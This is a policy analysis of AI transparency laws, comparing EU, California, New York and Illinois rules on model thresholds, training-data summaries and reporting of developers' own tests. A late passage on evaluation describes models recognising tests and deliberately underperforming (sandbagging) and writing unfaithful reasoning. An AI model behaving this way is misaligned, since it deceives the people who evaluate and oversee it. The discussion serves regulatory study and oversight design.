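Laws can also identify companies instead of models. Bommasani and colleagues warn against ordinary measures of company size. Counting employees could miss OpenAI and Anthropic, which are relatively small, while including big firms in other industries that are only trying AI out. The state laws avoid including those firms by setting thresholds for both revenue and the size of a training run. But a start-up that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing would fall below the revenue threshold and avoid most of the duties. Spending on AI research is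 a better measure, though companies might still argue about which spending counts. It would also cover the company with ten models just under the training threshold, provided the law did not also require a model above it.

A trigger based on reach would cover models with many users. The EU's Digital Services Act does this for online platforms, with extra rules for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Similarly, the AI Act lets officials consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. This approach makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as biased software for screening job applicants, but much less for biological weapons, where one user may be enough. A model that a company uses only internally may have no outside users, and the developer of an open-weight model often can't count its users.

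New York and Illinois have added a registration requirement to their compute thresholds. From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services before operating a frontier model in New York. According to Future of Privacy Forum, the statement covers the company's ownership structure, business addresses and designated contacts. Developers must update it at least every two years and after a change of ownership or another material change. They share the cost of running the scheme and can face penalties of up to $1,000 a day for not complying. Illinois sets the same maximum penalty for operating without a current statement or providing false information. California has no such register.

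Registration gives officials a list of the companies that accept they have to report, though it doesn't determine which companies must. Officials can compare the list with published estimates of compute and ask why a company is missing. This partly addresses the concern that companies will quietly decide a law doesn't cover them. A full year of the penalty comes to $365,000, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. A register of companies also doesn't identify unreleased models, which are much harder to find than companies.

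### Broad or narrow scope

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a reporting duty that extended beyond frontier models, but the American laws cover only those models. Each approach suits one of the institute's two reasons for reporting. Concentrating on the largest models makes sense for early warning of new capabilities, which usually appear there first. A high compute threshold makes little sense for enforcing data protection, equality and copyright law, because a developer can break all three with a model a hundredth of the size. A recruitment tool built on that smaller model could discriminate against thousands of people.

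Small models may also be dangerous in their own right. Governor Newsom cited this risk when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in 2024. He warned that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

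The main objection to a broad duty is the burden on small developers, which depends as much on what the law requires as on where it sets the threshold. SB 1047 paired 10^26 FLOP with a training cost of $100 million and 10^25 with $10 million. At that rate, a model at the EU's lowest threshold of 10^23 would have cost roughly $100,000 to train, and it would cost less today because computing has become cheaper. A company that can spend $10 million on one training run can afford to file a report on it. For a university group with a $100,000 model, a yearly independent audit could cost more than training the model did.

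Open-weight developers often cannot know who uses their models or for what, so a duty to report on users could be impossible for them to meet. Many already publish much of what a regulator would ask about training, so reporting it would take them little extra work. The EU's approach is probably the best compromise. It sets a few basic duties for most foundation models and heavier ones for those near the frontier. This meets much of the institute's concern without making every small developer report as much as OpenAI. But it also gives regulators more reports to read, which is a problem if they have few staff.

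California may now broaden the scope of its rules. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations that included baseline standards for all AI companies (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would strengthen SB 53 with changes including faster incident reports and evaluators placed inside companies. AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly supports the bill.

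On the May 2026 estimates, that change would increase the number of models above California's threshold from three to about 18. The bill would also define large developers differently. According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the strictest requirements would apply to those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would cover the rich start-up with no sales but still leave out most AI companies. Merrick's distilled model, at 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would remain below the threshold.

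## Training data and access to it

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for access to the data that developers use to train their models. The EU and California have since required developers to publish a summary of their training data, but neither summary law gives outsiders a right to see the data itself. Whether a summary is enough depends on what a regulator wants to find out.

### Four levels of access

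"Disclosing training data" can mean at least four different things. Suppose a regulator wants to know about the 15 trillion tokens Merrick used to train its large model.

- In a public summary, Merrick would describe the data over a few pages in general terms, such as "web pages, licensed books and computer code".
- In an itemised record of sources, Merrick would list each dataset, website and purchased collection, with dates and licences. It could publish the list or send it to the regulator in confidence.
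- With a right to search or sample, the regulator could check whether a particular text is in the data, or draw documents at random and read them. Merrick would keep the data.
- With full inspection under secure conditions, the regulator's experts could go through the whole dataset and the software that filtered it, using computers from which they could not take copies.

This table shows how far each level would help with four questions that a regulator might have.

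| | Did Merrick use this author's book? | Is there unlawful personal data or abuse material? | Did Merrick remove hazardous biology? | Did test questions leak into training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | No answer | Merrick's general account of its filters | No answer, unless Merrick volunteers one | No answer, unless Merrick volunteers one |
| Itemised record | Sometimes, if it names the book or a public dataset that contains it | Points to suspicious sources | Shows which biology collections Merrick used | Shows whether Merrick used the test itself, but not copies on other websites |
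| Search or sample | Search finds exact copies | Sampling finds it unless it is rare | Search finds known papers, and sampling estimates how much is left | Search finds exact copies |
| Full inspection | Yes, in most cases | Yes, in most cases | Yes, including how well the filter worked | Yes, in most cases |

It is difficult to check how well Merrick filtered out hazardous biology, because the finished dataset doesn't show what was removed. A search for known papers might show that the filter missed some. To judge the filter properly, inspectors would also need its code and a sample of what it rejected.

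Searching training data for exact wording can also mislead. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which language models reproduced passages by stitching together fragments, even though such a search would have found no match. A developer could exploit this by slightly altering its copies of a text. The search would also miss a test question that someone had paraphrased or translated.

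### What a random sample can find

Suppose 1 document in 10,000 in Merrick's dataset is unlawful, perhaps because it contains stolen medical records. If the regulator draws 30,000 documents at random, the chance that all of them are lawful is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. The sample therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one unlawful document, and on average it will include three. The regulator could not learn about these documents from a summary that described the source as "publicly available web data".

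The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise an unlawful document when they see one. If they miss half, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 78%. The regulator also has to choose the sample, because Merrick could leave out the documents it was worried about.

A dataset can contain many unlawful documents even if a sample contains none. If the regulator found none in a sample of 30,000, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 documents in the dataset were unlawful. But in a dataset of 10 billion documents, up to a million could still be unlawful. For abuse material, where even one image matters, it makes more sense to compare every file with a list of digital fingerprints of known images. This requires running software on the whole dataset, and it cannot find images that aren't on the list.

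Sampling is almost useless for finding one named work. If an author's novel is a single document among 10 billion, a sample of 30,000 has about a 3 in a million chance of including it. A search could find it in one query. To answer both the author's question and the one about medical records, a regulator needs the power to sample and search the data.

### What the EU template requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty covers open-source models and every stage of training, including fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025) provides the form developers must complete.

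| Part of the form | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| Provider and model | Contact details, the model versions covered, any existing model it modified, and the EU release date |
| Overall data | One of three size ranges each for text, images, audio and video; the types of content; the latest collection date; the languages |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset, meaning one with over 3% of the public data of its type; a general description of the rest |
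| Commercially licensed data | Whether it has licences from rights holders, and for which types of data |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones that are already publicly known; a general description of the others |
| Crawled websites | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour; the collection period; the kinds of site; the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it used people's conversations with the model or data from its other products, and which products |
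| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |
| Other sources | A description of, for example, books it scanned or examples that paid workers wrote |
| Copyright opt-outs | How it respects website owners' refusals to let others mine their content |
| Illegal content | A general description of how it avoids or removes such content |

A crawler is a program that collects web pages automatically. Small and medium-sized companies may list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

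The form gives the most detail about data that was already public. For licensed data, the developer only has to tick boxes, on the reasoning that rights holders already know about the contracts they signed. Developers do not have to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources, and the size ranges are very wide. The think tank Open Future had proposed precise figures, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the Commission chose broad ranges instead. Merrick would tick "more than 10 trillion" tokens for text whether it had used 15 trillion or 42 trillion. With 400 billion parameters in either case, its model would exceed the American compute threshold at 42 trillion tokens but not at 15 trillion, so the form does not help in checking which laws apply.

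The form has no field for test questions or hazardous biology. Its section on illegal content does not cover hazardous biology, because most biology papers are legal, although some may be dangerous in combination. The form also does not require developers to list individual works, which the European Commission argues would go beyond the "summary" that the Act calls for. For domains outside the top 10%, the Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site. This recommendation is voluntary; if it were binding, it would give rights holders a limited right to search.

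Developers had to start publishing summaries of their training data for new models on 2 August 2025, and have until 2 August 2027 for older ones. The AI Office will check whether a summary meets the requirements, but not whether the developer used any particular work. It can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What California's AB 2013 requires

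California's AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It has no compute threshold. It covers developers of generative AI systems available to Californians, including systems they released or substantially modified since January 2022, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It exempts only systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely for flying aircraft, and national security systems available only to federal bodies. Lawyers and scholars disagree about whether the Act applies to businesses that fine-tune someone else's model. Goodwin thinks it may, whereas Shen and colleagues understand late amendments to have limited it to the original developer.

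Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites, covering twelve categories. These include where the data came from, how it serves the system's purpose, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. They must also state whether they bought or licensed any of it, how they cleaned it, and whether they used synthetic data.

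An early version of California's AB 2013 required "a description" of the training data. Legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" after companies raised concerns about trade secrets and feasibility, and later allowed general ranges in place of figures. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law never defines "high-level". There is also no standard form, so companies' statements are hard to compare.

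### What developers have published

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted AB 2013 statements by the day the law took effect, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. OpenAI's short statement described its sources as public data, data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI, from advertising tools to YouTube. Shen and colleagues found that Anthropic's statement was the most detailed and tried to address every required item, but they judged none of the three specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

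Compliance with the EU rules was slower. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both models came with only very brief descriptions of their training data, far short of the completed form.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for all available summaries in January 2026. They found four, plus a Microsoft file with a similar structure that the company had not labelled as a summary. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They scored each document on up to 242 points, giving more weight to the more important points, and calculated separate percentages for transparency and usefulness.

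Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Many more summaries had appeared by the time the AI Office could issue fines. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, graded the new ones. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports a typical grade of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its many editions they had used. None listed the domains they had crawled, although the form asks for them. The lab found only one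 summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax. It later reported on its *GPAI Training Transparency* page that it had found 80 summaries and believed 46 models still lacked one.

The letter grades depend partly on judgement. The researchers chose the weights and treated the form's optional fields as compulsory. In the first study, one person did the scoring and a second checked it, which is less rigorous than having both score separately and comparing the results. But anyone can check whether a summary lists domain names.

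OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's EU release in September, is a good example of how a developer can complete the form and reveal little:

- The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, with no edition.
- Where the form asks for domain names, OpenAI gives kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources.
- When asked whether it has licences from rights holders, OpenAI ticks neither yes nor no, but a third box marked "Other" that is not on the Commission's form.
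- It gives the crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so this probably includes pages that someone else collected.
- Its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules and matching files against digital fingerprints.

The summary contains some useful facts. It names GPTBot as the crawler, and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data. It confirms that OpenAI may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, if their privacy settings allow it. But a regulator could not use the summary to answer any of the four questions in the first table.

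### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues argue that disclosure laws like these rest on three mistakes. Their paper dates from January 2026, so later events partly test that argument.

Shen and colleagues call the first mistake the specification gap, meaning that the disclosures a law requires do not match its purpose. They list the goals people have for data transparency and work out the least disclosure that would achieve each. Consumers who want to avoid products trained on personal data need only a truthful statement about whether such data was used. An author checking whether a developer used their book, or a person looking for their own details, needs to be able to search the dataset, and no current policy requires developers to allow that. Auditors checking how well the data represents different groups need a large random sample or the whole dataset.

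This is largely right, but a good summary could do slightly more than this implies. If Merrick names a public dataset and the exact edition it used, an author can download and search it without any access to Merrick's computers. The EU form could have let authors do this for the largest public datasets, but it mostly hasn't because developers leave out the edition. This part of the problem comes from poor compliance as much as from the design of the law.

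*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that even much more detailed lists of training data would not be enough, because they would not explain why a developer chose that data. A crawler's rules for which pages to visit first, for example, can favour older, well-linked English-language sites. A regulator investigating discrimination would need records of such choices as well as the data. Those records matter less for a copyright claim, where the main dispute is often whether the developer copied the work at all.

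The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone makes companies do. Many proposals for AI transparency use nutrition labels as a model, and Shen and colleagues cite American food labels as a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped this kind of sampling, and it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

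AB 2013 looks even weaker. It doesn't put any agency in charge of enforcement, so the state's attorney general will probably enforce it under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if a developer's failure to disclose cost them money, which is hard for an author to show.

The early evidence for this argument is mixed. OpenAI and Google met the deadline under California's AB 2013, which carries no specific penalty, but at that point neither had published an EU summary, five months after that duty began. The most likely reason is that a few vague paragraphs may satisfy AB 2013, while the EU form requires names. Enforcement seems to matter most when a law requires a company to disclose something it would rather not reveal. The number of EU summaries the researchers could find rose from four in January to 39 in August, when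 fines became possible. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began.

The threat of fines probably led developers to publish documents, but it did not make those documents specific. That may change. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August. A sensible test of its resolve would be whether it insists that developers disclose the missing domain names.

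The third mistake, the impact gap, is to assume that disclosure will change what companies do. Shen and colleagues give three reasons it may not. Readers may not understand the documents, just as American home buyers struggle with some 50 disclosure forms for a federal home loan. They may have no alternative to switch to, because most leading models are trained on as much of the internet as their developers can collect. And companies can comply in unhelpful ways. After an American law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, since companies were less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little.

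Google's AB 2013 statement looks like the AI equivalent. In it, Google says its datasets "may include or reference" material under copyright, trademark or patent protection. This is almost certainly true and protects Google from a charge of concealment, but it gives authors no information they can act on.

The first two of these reasons apply mainly to consumers. A data protection authority can investigate the developer and order it to stop, so it doesn't need a rival product to switch to. It can also hire people who understand the documents, though Shen and colleagues doubt that existing agencies have enough such staff. So although the impact gap is a good argument against relying on public summaries, it is a much weaker argument against giving a regulator a detailed record or access to the data.

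### What developers object to

Developers say that their choice of data is a trade secret. The claim has some merit, because a model's quality depends partly on which sources the developer picks, how it filters them and in what proportions it mixes them. OpenAI disclosed the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) attributes the wider decline in openness to competition. xAI, which is challenging AB 2013 in court, says the law gives competitors a "roadmap" to how it trains its models.

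The EU form already leaves out the mix, and the objection is to publication, so Merrick could send a regulator an itemised record in confidence. A search that returns only yes or no would reveal very little about the mix, but a competitor allowed millions of searches could gradually map the dataset. Any search service would therefore need limits on who could use it and how often.

Another objection is that the datasets are too large to itemise. Software can search a list of 10 billion documents, even though nobody could read it all, and the EU asks only for domain names. If Merrick had crawled 30 million domains, the top 10% would be 3 million names. At about 20 characters each, they would fit in a 60-megabyte file, which the Commission allows developers to provide as a download.

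The researchers who graded the summaries argued in Tech Policy Press that if small developers can produce them, well-funded labs should be able to as well. This is partly fair, but some of the small developers had less to describe. Bria AI, which scored 87% for transparency, said it used only licensed data, and the form requires very little detail about licensed data.

Itemising training data is much harder if it means identifying who owns each document. Copyright applies as soon as someone creates a work, without registration, and a single web page can contain work by several people. Merrick can record where and when it got a page, but often cannot tell whose rights are involved. A reporting duty should therefore cover the source and date of collection, but not ownership.

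Developers also worry that disclosure will get them sued. Shen and colleagues think some may rationally prefer to break a disclosure law, because the penalty is small compared with what they could lose in a copyright or privacy case. But one declared purpose of the EU summary is to help people enforce their rights, so it is odd to object that disclosure could lead to lawsuits. The objection is stronger where a developer has done nothing unlawful. American courts have not settled when training on copyrighted work counts as fair use, and a developer that eventually wins still has to pay for years of litigation. Confidential reports to the regulator would reduce that risk, but they would help authors only if the regulator acted for them, and the AI Office has said it will not check individual works.

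So far, rights holders have gained little from the summaries. The most practical benefit is the name of a developer's crawler, which lets website owners opt out of future collection but does nothing about pages the developer already has. The AI Accountability Lab found that Mistral, among others, had not named its crawler. The lab also found that the summaries mentioned none of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. For instance, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summaries list no domains.

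In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case in California, writers who were suing the company got permission to inspect its training data. This suggests that inspection is feasible, but the writers had to sue first. A search service run by a regulator would let authors check before suing, and would expose less of a developer's data than an inspection does.

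## Results of developers' own tests and audits

Knowing what went into a model gives only a rough idea of what it can do. Someone has to test it, and before release the developer usually does. This is why the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for the results of in-house audits in its 2023 proposal.

### Kinds of in-house evidence

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Merrick might give its model 200 exercises in breaking into simulated computer networks and count how many it completes. Completing an exercise proves that the model has the ability, at least under test conditions, but failing one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a more skilful tester might have got the same model to succeed.

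In red-teaming, people act as attackers. Merrick's red team might spend two weeks trying to trick the model into helping with a break-in, which it should refuse to do. If they succeed, Merrick learns about a specific weakness, but not how many others remain or how often real users would find them.

A risk assessment combines test results with judgements about who might misuse the model, how well the safeguards would hold and how bad the harm could be. Merrick might accept that its model can break into small companies' networks and still rate the risk as moderate, because it plans to sell access only to vetted customers. Officials can check a test score by repeating the test, but they need Merrick's reasoning to check a judgement like this one.

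The term "in-house audit" covers all of these tests and audits. The word "audit" can mislead, because the developer chooses the tests, runs them and grades the results.

### How much detail a regulator needs

Suppose Merrick finishes its network exercises and decides that the model is safe to release. It could report this in four ways:

- a conclusion, such as "the cyber risk is acceptable"
- a summary of results: the model completed 12% of the exercises, and Merrick's own rules call for stronger safeguards at 20%
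- full results with methods: the score from every run, the exercises, the marking rules, the version Merrick tested, and the tools and time it had
- raw records: everything the model wrote and did during each attempt

From the conclusion alone, a regulator would learn only that Merrick is willing to go ahead. With the summary, the regulator could compare the score with Merrick's 20% threshold, but could not judge whether the exercises were too hard or the threshold was too high.

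Full results would let regulators disagree with Merrick. They might notice, for instance, that Merrick gave the model only one attempt at each exercise, although a real attacker could keep trying. If the model succeeds at an exercise on 1% of attempts, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Raw records help explain why a model failed a test. It may have lacked the skill, had a broken tool, or refused to take part, and an attacker might be able to overcome a refusal. Nobody could read every record from a large set of tests, so to reach its own judgement, a regulator needs to receive full results and methods routinely and to have the right to see raw records on request.

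### What the EU and the American states require

The EU comes close to this. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the AI Act, commits developers of models in the Act's higher tier to send the AI Office a model report by the time of release. According to the Code's text in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the report must include:

- all test results relevant to understanding the model's severe risks, with the tasks, scoring and methods
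- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model performing at its full capability
- detailed reasons for judging the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold

Developers may redact the report only where national security law requires it. They must update it if something seriously undermines their reasons for release, and usually every six months for their most capable models.

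Five sampled attempts are too few to catch many faults. If a broken tool spoiled one attempt in ten, five random attempts would all look normal 59% of the time. The AI Office would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a spoiled one, so its right to ask for more is important.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Compliance with the AI Act is mandatory, and METR notes that companies that decline to sign the Code, such as Meta, must show in other ways that they comply. These companies have no fixed list of what to send.

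California requires much less. Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, a large frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of any outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its safety framework, but need not include full results, methods or raw records. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The New York and Illinois laws contain almost the same requirement.

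Developers can redact these reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, but SB 53 does not require them to send it to the state. State officials routinely receive the same information about test results as the public, plus confidential summaries of risks from internal use.

The laws also differ in which tests matter. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not help it gives to a human hacker. The EU Code covers both, as well as large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. An equality regulator might learn little from either report. The Code lists discrimination among the examples developers should draw on when they identify risks, but does not guarantee that the model report will include a test for bias against job applicants.

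### Safety frameworks that bind the developer

The state laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Under California's law, the framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what it does when a model reaches one. This makes a summary of test results more useful, because readers can compare the results with a standard the company set beforehand.

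A developer that fails to follow its own framework in California faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In New York, the maximum will be $3 million for repeat violations, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*.

The weakness of this approach is that each company writes its own rules. It can make its framework vague enough to be hard to violate, and can loosen it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. METR says New York's law requires more detailed frameworks than California's. New York requires a developer to describe how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one, but Gluck thinks this difference in wording may have no practical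 effect.

The EU Code gives developers less freedom. They must define measurable levels for each of the Code's main risks, including at least one level that the model has not reached. A company whose model reaches the top level therefore has to define a higher one. Developers also commit not to release a model unless they themselves judge its risks acceptable with a safety margin.

### GPT-6 Astra as an example

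OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, when the EU and California rules were both in force. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as its first to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

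Press reports and the system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, gave more detail. The Next Web (2026) reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and found two previously unknown flaws during testing. On 22 September OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

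This table shows which of these facts each set of rules would have required OpenAI to report.

| Fact about GPT-6 Astra | California: published report | EU Code: report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Yes, as the result of a risk assessment | Yes, with reasons for releasing it anyway |
| It scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 78.5% for the earlier model Sol | No, a summary could leave out the scores | Yes, with the methods |
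| It found two unknown flaws during testing | Probably not | Yes, with the raw record if that was important for understanding the risk |
| OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions | In summary, if its framework called for them | Yes, including their limitations |
| It has new results on updated alignment tests | No, unless OpenAI had substantially modified the model | Promptly if they undermined the case for release, otherwise in the next regular update |

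The public learned more about GPT-6 Astra than California's law required its developer to disclose. But a developer could leave out individual scores next time without breaking that law, and companies have withdrawn other kinds of information before.

Outside experts can also compare published system cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares a June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are but does not evaluate the models.

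### Selective reporting

Suppose Merrick's model has a dangerous capability that each run of a test detects half the time. Five independent runs would all miss it only about 3% of the time, because 0.5^5 is 1/32.

Now suppose Merrick runs the test five times but has to report only one run. The chance that at least one of the five finds nothing is 97%, and if one does, Merrick can report that clean run without saying anything false.

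For example, a regulator might initially think there is a 50% chance that the model has the capability. In this example, the test never gives a false alarm, and Merrick reports a clean run whenever it has one.

| What Merrick reports | Chance that the model has the capability |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One clean run, the only one it made | 33% |
| One clean run, which it picked from five | 49% |
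| Five clean runs, all that it made | 3% |

The reports in the second and third rows could be identically worded, even though one is useful evidence and the other is almost worthless. The regulator can't tell which it has without knowing how many runs Merrick made, so a reporting duty should cover every run, including any that the company abandoned.

Merrick could also pick which version of the model to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model with different safeguards, and a reassuring result for the more restricted version might not apply to the other. Or Merrick could keep changing a test until the result was favorable.

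The EU Code deals with much of this by asking for all relevant results, though the developer decides what is relevant. California prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a developer that ran a test five times and reported only one clean run. But the prohibition exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Officials who see only a summary may also never suspect that other runs exist.

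Reporting every run can help developers too. If a harmless model triggers a false alarm in 1% of tests, 100 independent tests have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Officials need to see all 100 results to put a false alarm in context.

### How honest results can mislead

Five test runs that don't find a capability are strong evidence that the model lacks it only if the runs are independent. If Merrick gave the model the same poor tools every time, all five could miss the capability for the same reason, and reporting them all would not help.

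Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation, and it is difficult. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 first stated that Fable 5 did best at "max" effort on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending machine business. In June 2026, two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected this to "high" effort. A tester who tried only the maximum setting would have underestimated the model.

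The EU Code commits developers to match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse a model. This is the right standard, but it is hard to meet because the developer has to guess what a determined attacker would try. A regulator should at least know which settings and tools the developer used and how much effort it put into improving the model's test score.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. If it deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging, repeating the test may only produce further misleading results. The Code requires developers to use techniques that reduce this risk, such as further training to bring out abilities the model did not show at first.

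Testers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before answering, which might include remarks about being tested. This check works only if people can follow the reasoning and it reflects how the model reached its answer. As one safeguard, the Code suggests filtering out training data that might make a model's written reasoning unfaithful.

When a model's reasoning is unreadable or unfaithful, raw records are less useful for explaining why the model failed a test. Developers should therefore report how much of the reasoning they could read, as well as what they found in it. The Code partly addresses this by listing less readable reasoning as an example of a change that a model report might need to describe.

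### Whether reporting discourages testing

Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose results gives developers a reason not to test rigorously, and this is a serious problem for the state laws. SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments a developer makes under its own framework, so a company that promises fewer tests will have fewer results to report. Gluck points out that neither California nor New York explicitly requires any specific test. METR reads the Illinois law as requiring a company to carry out the assessments in its framework, but the company still writes the framework.

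Suppose a test costs Merrick $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a problem that would cost another $50 million in delays and lawsuits once Merrick reported it. The test's expected cost is $1 million plus 20% of $50 million, or $11 million. If Merrick skipped a test that its framework promised, California could penalize it at most $1 million for one violation. On these figures, Merrick would save money by skipping the test, unless it also counted the damage that an undetected problem could do to its business.

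The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from penalties over what they honestly report. If this cut the cost of a bad result from $50 million to $5 million, the expected cost of testing would fall to $2 million. That is still more than the penalty for skipping the test, so a safe harbour works best alongside a duty to test and larger fines. The EU has both. Its Code commits developers to up-to-date evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

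SB 53's exemption for statements made in good faith is much narrower than a safe harbour, because it covers only honest mistakes. A developer that accurately reports unfavourable findings gets no protection from it.

A safe harbour should cover the report but not the company's later conduct. Merrick should not be fined for discovering that its model can break into networks. But if it then releases the model without safeguards and someone is harmed, that person should still be able to sue. Otherwise, companies could gain immunity for known dangers just by reporting them.

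The objection that mandatory reporting discourages testing is stronger for tests with little commercial value, such as those of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, than for tests developers would run anyway, such as coding tests, which may also reveal that a model can attack software. The tests with little commercial value are also the ones that it is most important for the law to require.

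### The comparison with drug regulation

Drug companies need test results to sell their products, so they cannot avoid unfavorable findings by declining to test. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts to examine whether foundation models could be overseen in a similar way to how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices.

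Before testing a high-risk product on people, a company sends the FDA its research plan, its hypotheses and the results of earlier tests. The company and the FDA agree on endpoints, the outcomes the trial will measure. After the trial, the company submits the data, a review of benefits and risks, the product's intended uses and limitations, and a plan for later changes. FDA staff examine the data and can inspect the company's records and premises. After approval, the public sees only a summary of the evidence.

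The institute gives a hypothetical example of software that guides a robotic arm to take blood. The developer plans a trial with 50 patients at each of 15 sites and aims to show 98% accuracy. Because it agreed the plan in advance, it can't quietly leave out the five worst sites or replace accuracy with a more flattering measure. Merrick could likewise file a plan before testing that states the number of runs and the result that would count as dangerous. None of the four AI laws requires a regulator to approve such a plan.

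The FDA's greatest advantage is its power to refuse approval. A company that submits too little evidence cannot sell its product. Under a reporting duty alone, Merrick could submit a poor report and release the model anyway, risking only a penalty for the report. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a related criticism in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which calls "mere transparency" insufficient. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants an approval process for foundation models too, but suggests starting with lighter approval requirements and stronger transparency so that regulators can learn what evidence to demand.

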